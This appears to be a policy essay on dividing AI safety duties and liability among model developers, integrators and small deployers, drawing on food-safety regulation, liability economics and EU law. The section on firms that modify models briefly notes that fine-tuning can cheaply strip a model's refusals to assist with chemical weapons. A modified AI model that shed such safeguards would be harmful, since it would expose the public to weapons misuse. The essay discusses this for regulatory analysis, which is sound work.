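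The model also assumes that the downstream firm either meets the floor or leaves the market. Small firms often do neither, as the caterers with copied checklists showed. Suppose the developer invests nothing because it expects the downstream firm to reach 0.4, but that firm adds only its usual 0.25 and writes a document saying it reached 0.4. Safety is then half what it would have been without the rule. Customers who could see this would pay less, so the developer would do better to keep investing, but if they believed the document, the developer would still earn 0.2 and have no reason to check the downstream firm's work.

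The assumption matters even more when the downstream firm can do nothing about a hazard. In the model, the developer would have to meet the whole floor itself, because otherwise its customer would withdraw and neither firm would earn anything. A real clinic is more likely to sign the form and keep using the product.

Treating safety as a single number is another large simplification, because it implies that safety work by the downstream firm can replace the same amount of work by the developer. This is roughly true of some hazards, such as wrong answers, which either firm can reduce. But a clinic's careful checking of its notes does not make up for a model that helps people build weapons. The developer cannot expect the clinic to prevent that misuse, although a law that counted both kinds of work as "safety" might let the developer leave it to the clinic.

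In the model, revenue also rises with safety, so firms invest in safety without being told to. This assumption is plausible when the paying customer suffers from the fault, as a doctor does when a note-taking program makes mistakes. It is less plausible for a hiring program that ranks women unfairly, because the employer, not the rejected women, pays for it. If the market gives the developer no reason to invest in fairness, the developer has no investment to withdraw, and a rule on the downstream firm cannot backfire in this way. The danger is greatest for faults that developers already have a commercial reason to fix.

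A developer with many kinds of customers may also have less to gain from cutting back on safety. In the published paper's example, the same safety floor applies to all three industries. If a law covered only hiring, a developer that made its model less safe would also lose revenue from doctors and banks, while only its hiring customers would have to make up for the lost safety.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) built a rival model in which weak rules do not backfire. One AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to answer customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, for instance when a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so the provider can charge them more for safer AI. In this model, a minimum safety level for either the provider or the agencies increases investment in safety.

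Tsoy says the results differ partly because Laufer and colleagues' model uses a simple cost formula and partly because it leaves out competition and bargaining. The point about bargaining is only partly fair, since Laufer and colleagues also let the two firms choose how to split the revenue, and weak rules still backfired. But in their worked example, with a floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm, safety fell only from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer took about 88% of the revenue, so it had reason to keep investing almost as much as before.

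In Tsoy's model, the agencies compete for customers, which generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between developers could make backfiring less likely, because downstream firms could choose a developer that had invested enough.

Tsoy does not conclude, however, that developers can be left alone. The provider may still invest too little, because its fee captures only part of the value its safety work has for others. Strict rules can also reduce profits enough to slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. The model covers only everyday errors, so it gives little reassurance about catastrophic risks.

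Both models are based on incentives, not on measurements of what developers do. A test may eventually be possible because the EU's high-risk duties, which fall mostly on integrators and deployers, start to apply in December 2027. If developers disclosed enough, researchers could compare their work on hiring-related faults before and after that date.

### Firms too poor to pay for the harm

Liability could restore some of the developer's incentive by making it pay when its model hurts somebody. Making only the deployer pay is less effective when the deployer has few assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) points out that a firm with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has.

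Suppose a restaurant's allergy chatbot has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $2,500 test would halve that chance. The test is worth doing because it prevents an expected $5,000 of harm. But a restaurant with $30,000 in assets can't lose more than that. The test reduces its expected loss by only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so the restaurant saves money by skipping it.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. If a court would accept the test as sufficient care, running it removes the restaurant's whole expected loss of $3,000, which is more than the test's $2,500 cost. A negligence rule therefore works better than strict liability on firms that are fairly poor, but not on the poorest. If the restaurant had only $20,000 in assets, it would skip the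 test under either rule.

Insurance is only a partial remedy. If the restaurant with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne. A government can make insurance compulsory, so that the price of using a risky product reflects all the harm it may do. But Shavell warns that a fully insured firm may take less care than before if the insurer cannot see how careful it is. An insurer would find it much harder to check whether the manager reads the chatbot's answers than whether the restaurant has a sprinkler.

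Shavell also considers requiring firms to have a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some that could afford to pay for the harm they are expected to cause. For example, a chemical plant might have expected losses of $100,000 but a worst case of several million dollars. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would keep out owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. A similar rule for AI would keep many small businesses from using it.

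Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a related party that has money and some control over what the poorer firm does. An AI developer is often such a party, since it can change the model and the terms on which others use it.

Shavell's analysis concerns firms that could reduce the risk by taking more care. If a deployer can't reduce the risk, more wealth would help it compensate a victim but not prevent the accident.

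### The least-cost avoider

A common principle in the economics of accident law is to put liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot invents ingredients because of a fault in the AI model. The developer might be able to correct the fault for $50,000, while 1,000 restaurants spending $500 each to work around it would spend $500,000, so the developer is the least-cost avoider. But if the chatbot is wrong because its instructions don't mention that the cook uses sesame oil, the restaurant is the least-cost avoider, since it can correct the error by adding one sentence.

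Often more than one firm could have helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that leaving any of them free of liability encourages that firm to do too little. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. The recruiter who signs off on a ranking could easily be in the supervisor's position.

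*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a simpler test, under which each firm is liable for the parts of the system it controls. Recording a downstream firm as the system's owner would not by itself make that firm responsible for parts it cannot control. The restaurant would not have to pay for a fault if someone could show that the fault was in the model.

A court may find it difficult to decide who should have prevented the accident because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes, nobody in the chain has a complete picture of the system. The court would have to combine the developer's test results, the integrator's settings and the restaurant's instructions. In a small case, this could cost more than the damages.

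### Contracts that push risk downstream

Even if the law makes the developer liable, its contract may shift the cost to the restaurant by requiring it to reimburse the developer for any damages. A small customer will usually have to accept those terms. This can be fair if the restaurant controls the hazard, because paying for damages gives it a reason to act, and it may get a lower price in return. It is a problem when the restaurant has to pay for a fault that only the developer can fix.

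Laufer and colleagues see a similar pattern in delivery work. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving firms that deliver parcels for Amazon, and described how strict Amazon policies put pressure on those firms. Amazon denies liability for such crashes, arguing that the contractor is responsible.

A deployer's promise to reimburse the developer is worth only as much as the deployer can pay. If the developer owes a victim $100,000 and the restaurant that promised to reimburse it has $30,000, the developer loses $70,000. The developer therefore keeps some incentive to prevent the harm, as long as the victim can claim from it directly. If the victim can claim only from the restaurant, the victim bears the $70,000 loss.

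When both firms can pay, changing who is liable may make less difference. Tsoy also examined a version of the travel-agency model in which the provider was liable for accidents, and got similar results. One likely reason is that the provider and the agencies can adjust the fee to reflect who pays.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives victims a direct claim against several firms in the supply chain. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to a recital, software is a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

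The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that built it into a product. An AI model inside a chatbot would probably count as a component. Suppose the restaurant's chatbot tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts, and the customer ends up in hospital. The customer's claim would depend on what went wrong:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Who is probably liable under the Directive |
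|---|---|
| A defect in the AI model | The integrator and the developer, each for the full amount |
| The integrator's design, such as switching off a search that the model needed | The integrator; the developer has a defence |
| A defective update supplied by the integrator | The integrator, which cannot argue that the product was safe when first sold |
| A wrong ingredient list from the restaurant | Nobody, though the restaurant may be liable under national law |

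The Directive therefore places fairly little liability on a business that only uses an AI product, and more on one that changes it. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer. Where no other safety rule defines a substantial modification, the term includes a change of purpose that the original manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard. A restaurant that reconfigured its ordering system to answer allergy questions might make a substantial modification without realising it.

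Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. These rules could reveal test results that a small deployer would not have obtained by asking.

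A contract cannot limit the victim's rights. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal commentary, advises businesses to revisit their contracts with this in mind and to check that their insurance covers the wider range of firms that can now be liable. But the European Union left more freedom over how firms divide the cost of compensation among themselves. Under national law, a firm that has compensated a victim can try to recover money from other liable firms.

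A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in the contract not to recover damages from that firm. The manufacturer doesn't have to agree to this, and the victim can still sue the small firm. The arrangement suits a small supplier with a large customer, such as a ten-person company whose speech software goes into a carmaker's dashboard.

In AI supply chains, a small integrator often builds on a very large developer's model. The integrator is liable for the whole product, including defects in the model, and has to recover the money from the much richer developer. The Directive doesn't stop the developer from ruling that out in its standard terms, although national law might. Colorado's new AI law, by comparison, voids some indemnities.

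A small integrator that builds on a free and open-source model could also bear the whole cost of the model's defects, with nobody to recover it from, because the Directive does not cover such software when it is supplied outside a commercial activity. A small European firm that imports an American AI product can be liable too, since importers are liable for defective products from manufacturers based outside the EU.

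The Directive reduces the problem of firms too poor to pay, but only when the model is defective. Suppose the hospitalised customer is owed €100,000 and the integrator has €30,000. If the defect was in the model, the customer can claim the full amount from the developer. If it was in the integrator's design, the customer may get only €30,000. National governments may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, but the Directive does not require them to.

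The Directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover the loss of a job to a woman whom a hiring program unfairly rejected. She may have a claim under discrimination law, but usually against the employer or the agency. The Directive therefore gives a developer a financial reason to prevent physical harm such as allergic reactions, but almost no financial reason to help a 30-person agency find out whether its rankings are fair.

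## Substitutes for in-house expertise: ready-made plans, exemptions and shared help

A small business that gets little help from its suppliers can sometimes get expertise elsewhere. In guidance for governments, FAO/WHO list ways to help food businesses do this, including model plans, training, financial support and technical advisers, and warn that no single solution is best everywhere. Governments have also tried exempting small firms from requirements or giving them longer to prepare.

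### A ready-made plan for caterers

Most of the British evidence on ready-made plans concerns Safer Food, Better Business, a pack for small caterers that the Food Standards Agency began developing in 2002 and issued in 2006. *Factors Constraining the Implementation of Hazard Analysis* (Dawkins, 2015) describes it as a "bottom up" project in which caterers supplied guidance. The pack covers cross-contamination, cleaning, chilling, cooking and management.

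West Norfolk Council's *Special Edition Food and Safety Newsletter* (2026) explains how to use the pack. It consists mostly of "safe methods", sheets that each give an instruction, the reason for it and a space for the owner to write what the business does. The back of a sheet may list what to check, what to do if something goes wrong and how to stop it happening again. An owner who doesn't serve rice marks the rice sheet "not applicable". Somebody signs a diary every day, and the owner reviews it every four weeks.

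A café owner who serves roast chicken therefore doesn't have to find out which bacteria live in poultry or which steps are critical. The Agency's experts have already done that part of the analysis, and the owner only has to recognise which sheets apply. Taylor and Taylor (2008) point out in *A new method of HACCP for hospitality* that caterers can comply with the HACCP principles without ever hearing the jargon. Jargon was an obstacle for many businesses. Among the London food businesses that Dawkins found not complying with the hazard-analysis duty, 71% had trouble with the terminology and 73% lacked practical guidance, but only 17% blamed a lack of money.

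The pack also requires less precision and fewer records than a conventional plan. Dawkins notes that it accepted clear juices as a sign that meat was cooked, while a guide from the environmental health officers' professional body gave a core temperature of 75°C. A cook can check the juices without a probe, but two cooks may disagree about whether they are clear. Caterers using the pack need to record a temperature only when something has gone wrong. This gives them less reason to invent readings, as somebody did at the South Wales butcher's, but an empty diary page could mean either that the fridge was cold or that nobody checked it.

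### How well the pack works

Taylor and Taylor, who developed the method, report piloting it for three years with more than 300 people and say the project proved that it worked. Taylor (2008) reports in *A new method of HACCP for the catering and food service industry* that the Food Standards Agency validated the method and judged that it met the 2006 legal requirements. In an earlier account, *Safer food, better business*, Taylor and Taylor reported only that preliminary feedback from some of the hardest businesses to reach suggested the system "may be successful".

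Juliano and Service (2015) interviewed 252 small and medium-sized caterers, most with five or fewer employees at the site, for *FSA baseline study with SME food businesses*. Some 92% rated the packs helpful as a source of information, although 20% of the caterers said they often ran out of time to fill in the diary and 35% wanted more help with the regulations. These answers show that the pack reached very small businesses, which few of the remedies for AI have done, but not that owners who found it helpful cooked food safely.

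A ready-made plan spares the owner most of the analysis, but somebody still has to carry out the checks. West Norfolk Council reported in 2026 that some businesses were still using the original 2006 pack, which lacks later additions such as the section on allergens. Officers often found that staff had signed off opening and closing checks without doing them, or before the shift had ended. Some owners had apparently never read the instructions.

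The pack also works only for ordinary cooking. If a chef wants to roast a joint slowly overnight, at a lower temperature than the pack recommends, the business has to show that its own method is safe. The pack provides a "Prove It" sheet for recording the oven setting, the times and the final core temperature, but deciding whether those figures make the meat safe takes the expertise the pack was supposed to replace. The pack isn't meant for manufacturers either, and West Northamptonshire Council's *Safer Food Better Business (SFBB)* directs them to HACCP instead.

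Somebody also has to write the ready-made plans. European food law allows for guides to particular trades, which makes sense because one baker's process is much like another's. But the UK government's *Enforcement of Regulation in Small Food Manufacturing Businesses* (2013) found that only six guides seemed to exist, and that businesses had to pay £10 for each.

### Coaching in Camden

Dawkins, a food safety officer in the London borough of Camden, tested the effect of giving caterers personal help as well as written materials. In 2006 the council invited 274 of its higher-risk food businesses to free coaching sessions. Each session lasted two and a half hours and was attended by people from five to eleven businesses. Dawkins and a colleague explained the law, set exercises based on kitchen problems, and handed out monitoring sheets and a simple plan that each owner could adapt. About a month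 later, Dawkins visited each business, worked out with the owner where food could become unsafe, and put up laminated reminders in English and the staff's main language.

Of the 274 businesses, 92 attended a session and 78 also received a visit. Dawkins compared those 78 with higher-risk businesses inspected before the project.

| | Before the project | After coaching and a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and effective controls | 5% | 33% |
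| Effective controls, with or without an analysis | 48% | 85% |

Nearly 90% of the coached businesses also received a better risk score than before. These are large improvements, but the project had no control group, and the two samples contained different businesses. The coached owners had chosen to attend, and Dawkins both ran the project and scored the results. The invitation also spelled out the consequences of breaking the law, so some owners may have improved because they feared those consequences.

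About half of the coached businesses had effective controls but no hazard analysis of their own, so they did not comply with the official criteria. Dawkins argues that they should count as safe, because a caterer who keeps raw meat away from salad protects customers whether or not they have analysed why. This is a good argument for a café with a conventional menu, since somebody else's analysis will fit it. It is weaker for a business that does something unusual, where the standard controls may miss a hazard that nobody has looked for.

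Coaching takes a lot of officers' time, though perhaps less than expected. Thirteen sessions with two officers each took 65 officer-hours. If each of the 78 visits took two hours, the total was about 221 hours, or just under three hours per business, excluding travel and preparation. At that rate, coaching all of Camden's roughly 1,900 higher- and medium-risk businesses would take about 5,400 hours, or more than three full-time officers for a year.

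Other evidence suggests that small businesses need a person to turn to. When England began licensing butchers in 2000, the government paid for consultants to help them. Dawkins cites an evaluation in which 63% of butchers said they could not have set up a HACCP system without this free help. The Food Standards Agency kept paying for support after it issued its pack. Food Safety News (2009) reported that the agency awarded councils a fourth round of grants in 2009 to help businesses use the pack and meet hygiene law.

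Help has to come from someone who knows the trade. One cheese-maker told the British government's 2013 review about an inspector who objected to mould on cheese. Other small manufacturers complained that consultants with little experience of their industry had added controls to their plans, distracting them from the one or two that mattered.

Many new businesses get no visit of this kind. In Food Standards Scotland's *Small and Micro FBO Survey 2025*, 45% of businesses said they had received an advisory visit after registering with their council, and 51% said they had received written guidance. The survey had only 150 respondents, and some may have been recalling events from years before.

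### Control sheets and pre-approved equipment

Regulators in other fields have also done part of the analysis for small firms. In 2017 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) proposed a simpler hazard analysis for butchers, grocers, bakers, fishmongers and ice-cream shops. A conventional analysis requires the shopkeeper to know about particular bacteria and how dangerous each one is. In EFSA's version, the shopkeeper needs to know only that a biological, chemical or physical hazard or an allergen may be present, and that neglecting a control such as chilling could make someone ill. The proposal did not include a trial, so it doesn't show how many shopkeepers could use the system unaided.

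COSHH Essentials, a free tool from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, helps employers control exposure to chemicals at work. The manager of a furniture workshop enters the hazard warnings from a solvent's safety data sheet, the amount the workshop uses, and how easily the solvent evaporates. The tool uses these facts to recommend one of four approaches: general ventilation, extraction at the source, enclosing the process, or calling in a specialist. For the first three, the manager gets a sheet that describes the equipment and how to maintain it.

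The fourth answer is a useful safeguard, because a tool for non-experts should identify cases that need an expert. But the tool's advice depends on the supplier having classified the solvent correctly and on the workshop installing the extraction properly. The tool can also underestimate exposure. In 2006, Jones and Nicas compared its predictions with exposures measured at American workplaces that degreased metal or filled bags with powder, and found some exposures above the predicted range. So a workshop that follows its sheet exactly may still need somebody to measure the air.

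New Zealand's water regulator, Taumata Arowai, went further by approving complete sets of controls. A 2021 law, passed after contaminated water made thousands of people ill in the town of Havelock North, normally requires water suppliers to write a safety plan. A small supplier can instead adopt one of the approved sets, called an "acceptable solution". For a spring or bore, this includes filtering the water and disinfecting it with ultraviolet light. The regulator's experts have already decided that the combination deals with the likely microbes, so the supplier doesn't have to show this itself.

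An acceptable solution saves the supplier the cost of planning, but not of equipment. A farmer who supplies four neighbouring houses still has to buy the filter, replace the lamp and test the water. In 2025 the government removed the smallest shared domestic supplies, those serving up to about 25 people, from the regime, so it apparently considered even a pre-approved control too much to require of them.

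### Why ready-made controls need stable hazards

These schemes work because the hazards change slowly and are similar from one site to the next. *Salmonella* dies at the same temperature in every café, and ultraviolet light will damage microbes as well next year as it does today. One team of experts can therefore spend years on an analysis that thousands of businesses use for decades. A 2006 pack lacks the advice on allergens, but most of its advice on cooking chicken is probably still sound.

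When allergen advice changes, the Food Standards Agency can revise its pack in a day, but it can't make every café download the new version. Food Management Today reports that the agency's chief executive recently announced a campaign to get guidance to small businesses, which often miss the latest information on subjects such as allergies. If some caterers are 20 years behind on allergens despite annual inspections and printed packs, a restaurant is unlikely to keep up with guidance on a chatbot that its supplier updates every few months.

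This doesn't rule out ready-made controls for AI, but it affects which ones are worth writing. Suppose a trade association issues a sheet of instructions for restaurants that use chatbots. It might tell them to ask the chatbot 20 test questions about allergens and use it if all the answers are correct. But the next version of the model could answer differently, and an integrator could adjust the chatbot to pass those 20 questions. Another instruction might be to block all allergy questions and refer customers to a staff member with an up-to-date ingredient list. That control should keep working when the model changes, because it doesn't depend on the model answering correctly, though the restaurant still has to check that the block works.

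The more durable control removes a function the restaurant may have bought the chatbot to perform. It is also an option only where a business can do without the AI's judgement. The 30-person recruitment agency cannot block its program from ranking candidates, because ranking is the program's whole purpose. A sheet could include a reminder to read some low-ranked CVs, but it could not establish whether the ranking was fair.

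### Exemptions by size

Exempting small firms is cheaper than helping them. The US Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires most food factories to analyse their hazards and plan controls, but it exempts "qualified facilities". A business can qualify if it sells less than $1 million of food a year. It can also qualify with sales below $500,000 if most of them go directly to consumers or to local shops and restaurants. Both limits rise with inflation. An exempt business must still follow basic hygiene rules, and the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw the exemption after an outbreak.

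The case for the exemption is that a hazard analysis costs a small plant far more per pound of food than it costs a large one. A limit based on sales also restricts how many people the business can harm. At $4 a jar, a sauce-maker with $1 million in sales supplies 250,000 jars a year, which is a large number but far fewer than a national brand sells. However, a contaminated jar is just as harmful to the person who buys it when it comes from a small company.

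The British review of food manufacturing rejected size as a measure of risk, on the grounds that risk depends on a business's activities and processes. For example, a two-person firm that vacuum-packs cooked meat can be more dangerous than a biscuit factory with 200 employees.

Size is an even poorer guide to harm in software, because a firm can add users without adding staff. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million monthly users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. The expected number of people harmed is roughly the number a system reaches times the chance of harming each one. Suppose an AI system harms one person in 100,000 by giving them dangerously wrong medical advice. A two-person company that offers it as a free app to 2 million people would harm about 20 of them. A hospital with 5,000 staff that uses it for 20,000 patients would harm 0.2 on average, or about one patient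 across five such hospitals. Yet an exemption for organizations with few staff or low sales would cover the app company but not the hospital.

The app company is an integrator. Size and reach are more closely linked for a business that uses AI only on its own customers, since a restaurant with six staff can serve only a limited number of people. But thousands of restaurants may use the same chatbot. If the chatbot has a fault and every restaurant is exempt because of its size, none of them has to look for the problem, even though the combined harm could be as great as if a national chain had used it. An exemption for deployers therefore makes more sense if somebody further up the supply chain has to test the product.

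Size is still a useful but rough guide to which firms need help. A firm with six staff is unlikely to employ a statistician, whatever its product does. The World Health Organization uses the term "less developed" for businesses that struggle with HACCP, and Dawkins explains that this describes the state of their safety systems, not their staff numbers or output. A government could likewise base the amount of help a firm gets on what the firm can do, and the strictness of its duties on how many people the system affects and how badly. Colorado's repealed AI law moved in this direction by tying its small-business exemption to how the deployer used the system.

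### More time

A government can also keep the duty but postpone it. In 2005, Canada began requiring its large airlines to run safety management systems, the aviation equivalent of a HACCP plan. Each airline identifies its own hazards, controls them and checks the results. Transport Canada, the aviation regulator, planned to extend the requirement to small operators such as air taxis, but postponed the extension.

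The small operators included air taxis, which have more accidents and deaths than any other sector of Canadian commercial aviation, according to the Transportation Safety Board, the country's accident investigator. Air taxis often fly into remote places with short runways and little weather information. In 2016, after investigating a helicopter crash that killed four people, the board recommended that all commercial operators be required to have safety management systems.

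The accident figures don't show that the postponed rule would have prevented those crashes, and a small operator might have bought a manual and never used it. But a delay alone doesn't build capacity. An air taxi company with three pilots will be no better at analysing hazards in ten years unless somebody uses the time to train its staff or write a plan that fits its work. The EU's postponement of duties on high-risk AI will help small deployers only if standards, templates and advice arrive before the new dates.

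### What exists for AI deployers

Singapore's starter kit for testing AI applications is the closest counterpart to a ready-made plan, because deployers who use it don't have to invent their own tests. But a restaurant using the kit would have to supply its own answers, whereas a caterer's pack includes them. Deployers in the pilot before the kit had specialist help, so their experience doesn't show that a small business could manage with the kit alone.

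American hospitals have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They published it in September 2025. It recommends that a hospital:

- set up policies and a structure for governing AI
- protect patients' privacy and tell them about the AI where appropriate
- secure its data
- monitor the tools' performance after buying them
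- report safety problems confidentially
- assess risks and bias
- train its staff.

The guidance is sensible, but it describes the work and leaves the hospital to do it, so it resembles the seven HACCP principles more than a caterer's pack. A large hospital system can give each item to a department, while an independent hospital with 25 beds may have one person for all seven. The two organisations planned more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate, which might help if the playbooks cover specific products, such as note-writing programs, and specify how many notes to check. The national figures on how many hospitals test their models date from 2023 and 2024, before the guidance appeared, so they cannot show whether it has made a difference.

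The Joint Commission already sends surveyors into hospitals, an advantage the Singapore kit lacks. The surveyors could ask about AI and give advice during the same visit, much as food officers do. They would need to know enough about AI to avoid a mistake like the one made by the inspector who objected to mouldy cheese.

Regulatory sandboxes offer the most intensive help. In a sandbox, a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on how to comply. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, which are usually free for small firms. But they are designed for providers. A recruitment agency that only uses a CV-ranking program could take part alongside the company that makes it, but would have little reason to apply alone.

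Britain's financial regulator has run a sandbox since 2016, and its record suggests that such schemes can handle only a few firms. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to testing. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention, but the paper did not measure whether customers were safer.

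There is not yet evidence that ordinary small deployers use any of these three schemes, whereas the British catering pack has reached cafés with five staff. A sandbox could still help small deployers indirectly. If a regulator and an integrator spent six months working out how recruiters should check a CV-ranking program, they could publish the result as a two-page sheet for every agency that buys the program. The integrator would have to revise the sheet whenever it changed the program, and tell its customers about the revision.

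## Dividing duties for frontier models between developers, integrators and deployers

An integrator can keep an instruction sheet for recruiters up to date only if the developer tells it when the model changes. A law on frontier models therefore has to specify the duties that firms in the supply chain owe one another as well as the public. The main proposals differ on how much to require of firms that build on models they did not train.

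### Firms that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers firms that modify another company's model. A firm might fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of data, or build software that lets it use tools. The paper does not cover a clinic that uses a finished product without modifying it.

Their main worry is that these firms can undo the developer's safety work. A developer may train its model to refuse to help with chemical weapons, but another firm can cheaply remove the refusals without losing much of the model's ability. Fine-tuning on harmless data has also accidentally weakened some models' safeguards. Other modifications make a model more capable. In one analysis they cite, most of these raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Yet Williams and colleagues found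 surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, possibly because news reports rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model.

They compare three policies:

| Policy | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate firms that modify models | The regulator can act directly against a dangerous modification, and well-meaning firms learn what to do | It covers a large and varied group of firms, and some can't see enough of the model to find or fix a fault |
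| Make developers guard against risky modifications | It covers few firms, and several already monitor or restrict modifications | The regulator may be unable to act against the firm that made the change, and developers may ban useful changes |
| Clarify liability law and publish voluntary guidance | It needs no new regulatory system | Victims may struggle to prove fault, and firms can ignore the guidance |

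The number of firms matters because somebody has to supervise them. During 2023, the number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000. If thousands of firms had to write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), Williams and colleagues expect there would be too few experts to write them and too few regulators to read them. American meat inspection had the same problem with far fewer sites.

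They recommend publishing guidance now and, once a government regulates frontier models, requiring developers to plan for modifications. Governments should then watch whether modified models cause harm before regulating the firms that modify them. If regulation proves necessary, it would apply only to a firm that modifies a regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. That reason might be a warning from the developer or a large jump in the model's ability at dangerous tasks. The firm would have to register and show that its version is still acceptably safe.

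### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties among all the firms in the chain. A firm should have more responsibility if it controls the relevant part of the system, can foresee the harm, benefits financially from the AI, or has the skills and resources to act.

For many hazards, the four principles assign responsibility to the same firm. A developer controls how it trains a model, can foresee that somebody will ask the model for malware, earns money from it and employs specialists who can test it. But the principles can conflict when a firm is small. A five-person start-up with a popular app controls its own changes, profits from them and can foresee how customers will use the app, but it may not know how to test it. Teichmann suggests that such a firm should document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, while the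 original developer fixes faults in the underlying model. This split is reasonable if the developer has to respond when the start-up finds a fault.

Benefit is the weakest of the four criteria for deciding who should do the work. It is a good reason to make a clinic help pay for the safety of its note-taking program, but the clinic can pay through its subscription while the integrator runs the tests.

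### Making developers cooperate

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) proposes changes to the EU AI Act based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. Several companies said that nobody knew where one firm's responsibility ended and the next firm's began. The forklift maker Jungheinrich described a "chicken-and-egg problem", in which a supplier can't give a customer all the necessary information without knowing what the customer will use the AI for.

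Hacker and colleagues also found a gap in Article 25 of the Act. The original provider of a high-risk system has to help a firm that takes over its role, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such duty to an integrator that builds a high-risk product on it. The Act does require a written agreement between the developer and the integrator, but this is a weak substitute because regulators can penalise only a failure to sign one. If the developer sends useless documents, the integrator has to sue for breach of contract, perhaps in a foreign court.

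They propose to:

- state in the Act itself that minor changes to a model do not make a firm its provider
- make developers give high-risk integrators technical documentation, known failures, information about training data and reasonable access for testing, with fines for refusing
- give firms that modify a model a right to run the same inputs through the original
- set up a voluntary store of original models, and have courts presume that the original was at fault if its developer did not deposit it and a modified version hurts somebody
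- limit the exemption from documentation duties for open-source models to small and medium-sized developers.

The right to test the original model would be especially useful to a small integrator. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model to rank CVs and discovers that it ranks women lower. The firm could run the same 1,000 CVs through both versions. If the original ranks women just as low, the firm's training probably didn't cause the problem, and the firm would have evidence to show the developer. Developers eventually retire old models, so the test may become impossible unless somebody has kept a copy.

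The proposed duty to cooperate would keep the Act's existing loophole for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses in their terms. A developer might impose that ban on every customer as a precaution, even while selling access to companies that openly make recruitment software. A better law would ignore the prohibition if the developer knew about the use and kept accepting payment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that developers should state whether their model suits a high-risk use, and under what conditions. Such a statement would help an integrator more than a blanket ban.

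### The cybersecurity precedent

Governments have already tried to shift a similar burden in cybersecurity. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on its national strategy proposed moving responsibility away from individuals, small businesses and local governments. SecurityWeek quoted Kemba Walden, then the acting national cyber director, as saying "we tend to devolve responsibility for cybersecurity downward".

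The strategy's boldest proposal was to make software companies legally liable for insecure products, with protection for those that followed a recognised framework for secure development. Morrison Foerster's *The Biden Administration’s National Cybersecurity Strategy Calls for a Shift* pointed out that this would need legislation from Congress, and that the risk of massive liability might discourage companies with few resources from innovating. Congress passed no such law while Biden was in office. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, promoted the same idea as "secure by design", but the pledge it offered software companies in 2024 was voluntary.

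The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Under the timetable in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident.

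The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full only from December 2027 (Brombach 2026, *CRA Reporting*). From then on, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will also have to tell whoever makes or maintains that component. An AI integrator that traces a fault to the developer's model has no equivalent duty under the AI Act.

After three months of reporting, it is too early to know whether the Cyber Resilience Act has made products safer. The Act is also an imperfect precedent for AI. A security flaw is usually the same for every customer, so one update can fix it for all of them, although even a small business still has to install it. A chatbot's answer about sesame, however, may be right in one restaurant and wrong in the next. The precedent therefore supports making suppliers fix faults that their customers share, but it is a weaker argument for giving them every duty.

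### Giving duties to the firm that can act

These proposals suggest that each duty should go to the firm that can both detect the hazard and reduce it. If one firm can detect the hazard but only another can reduce it, the first should have to report it and the second should have to respond. If a duty stays with a deployer or a small integrator, its supplier should have to provide whatever help that firm needs to carry it out.

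*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software suppliers have sometimes passed risk management on to users. This can undermine risk management when those users have little control over the risk, which is a reason to tie duties to practical control.

A firm's ability has to mean what a firm in its position could reasonably be expected to do. Otherwise a large employer could escape its duty to check its hiring software by dismissing its only statistician.

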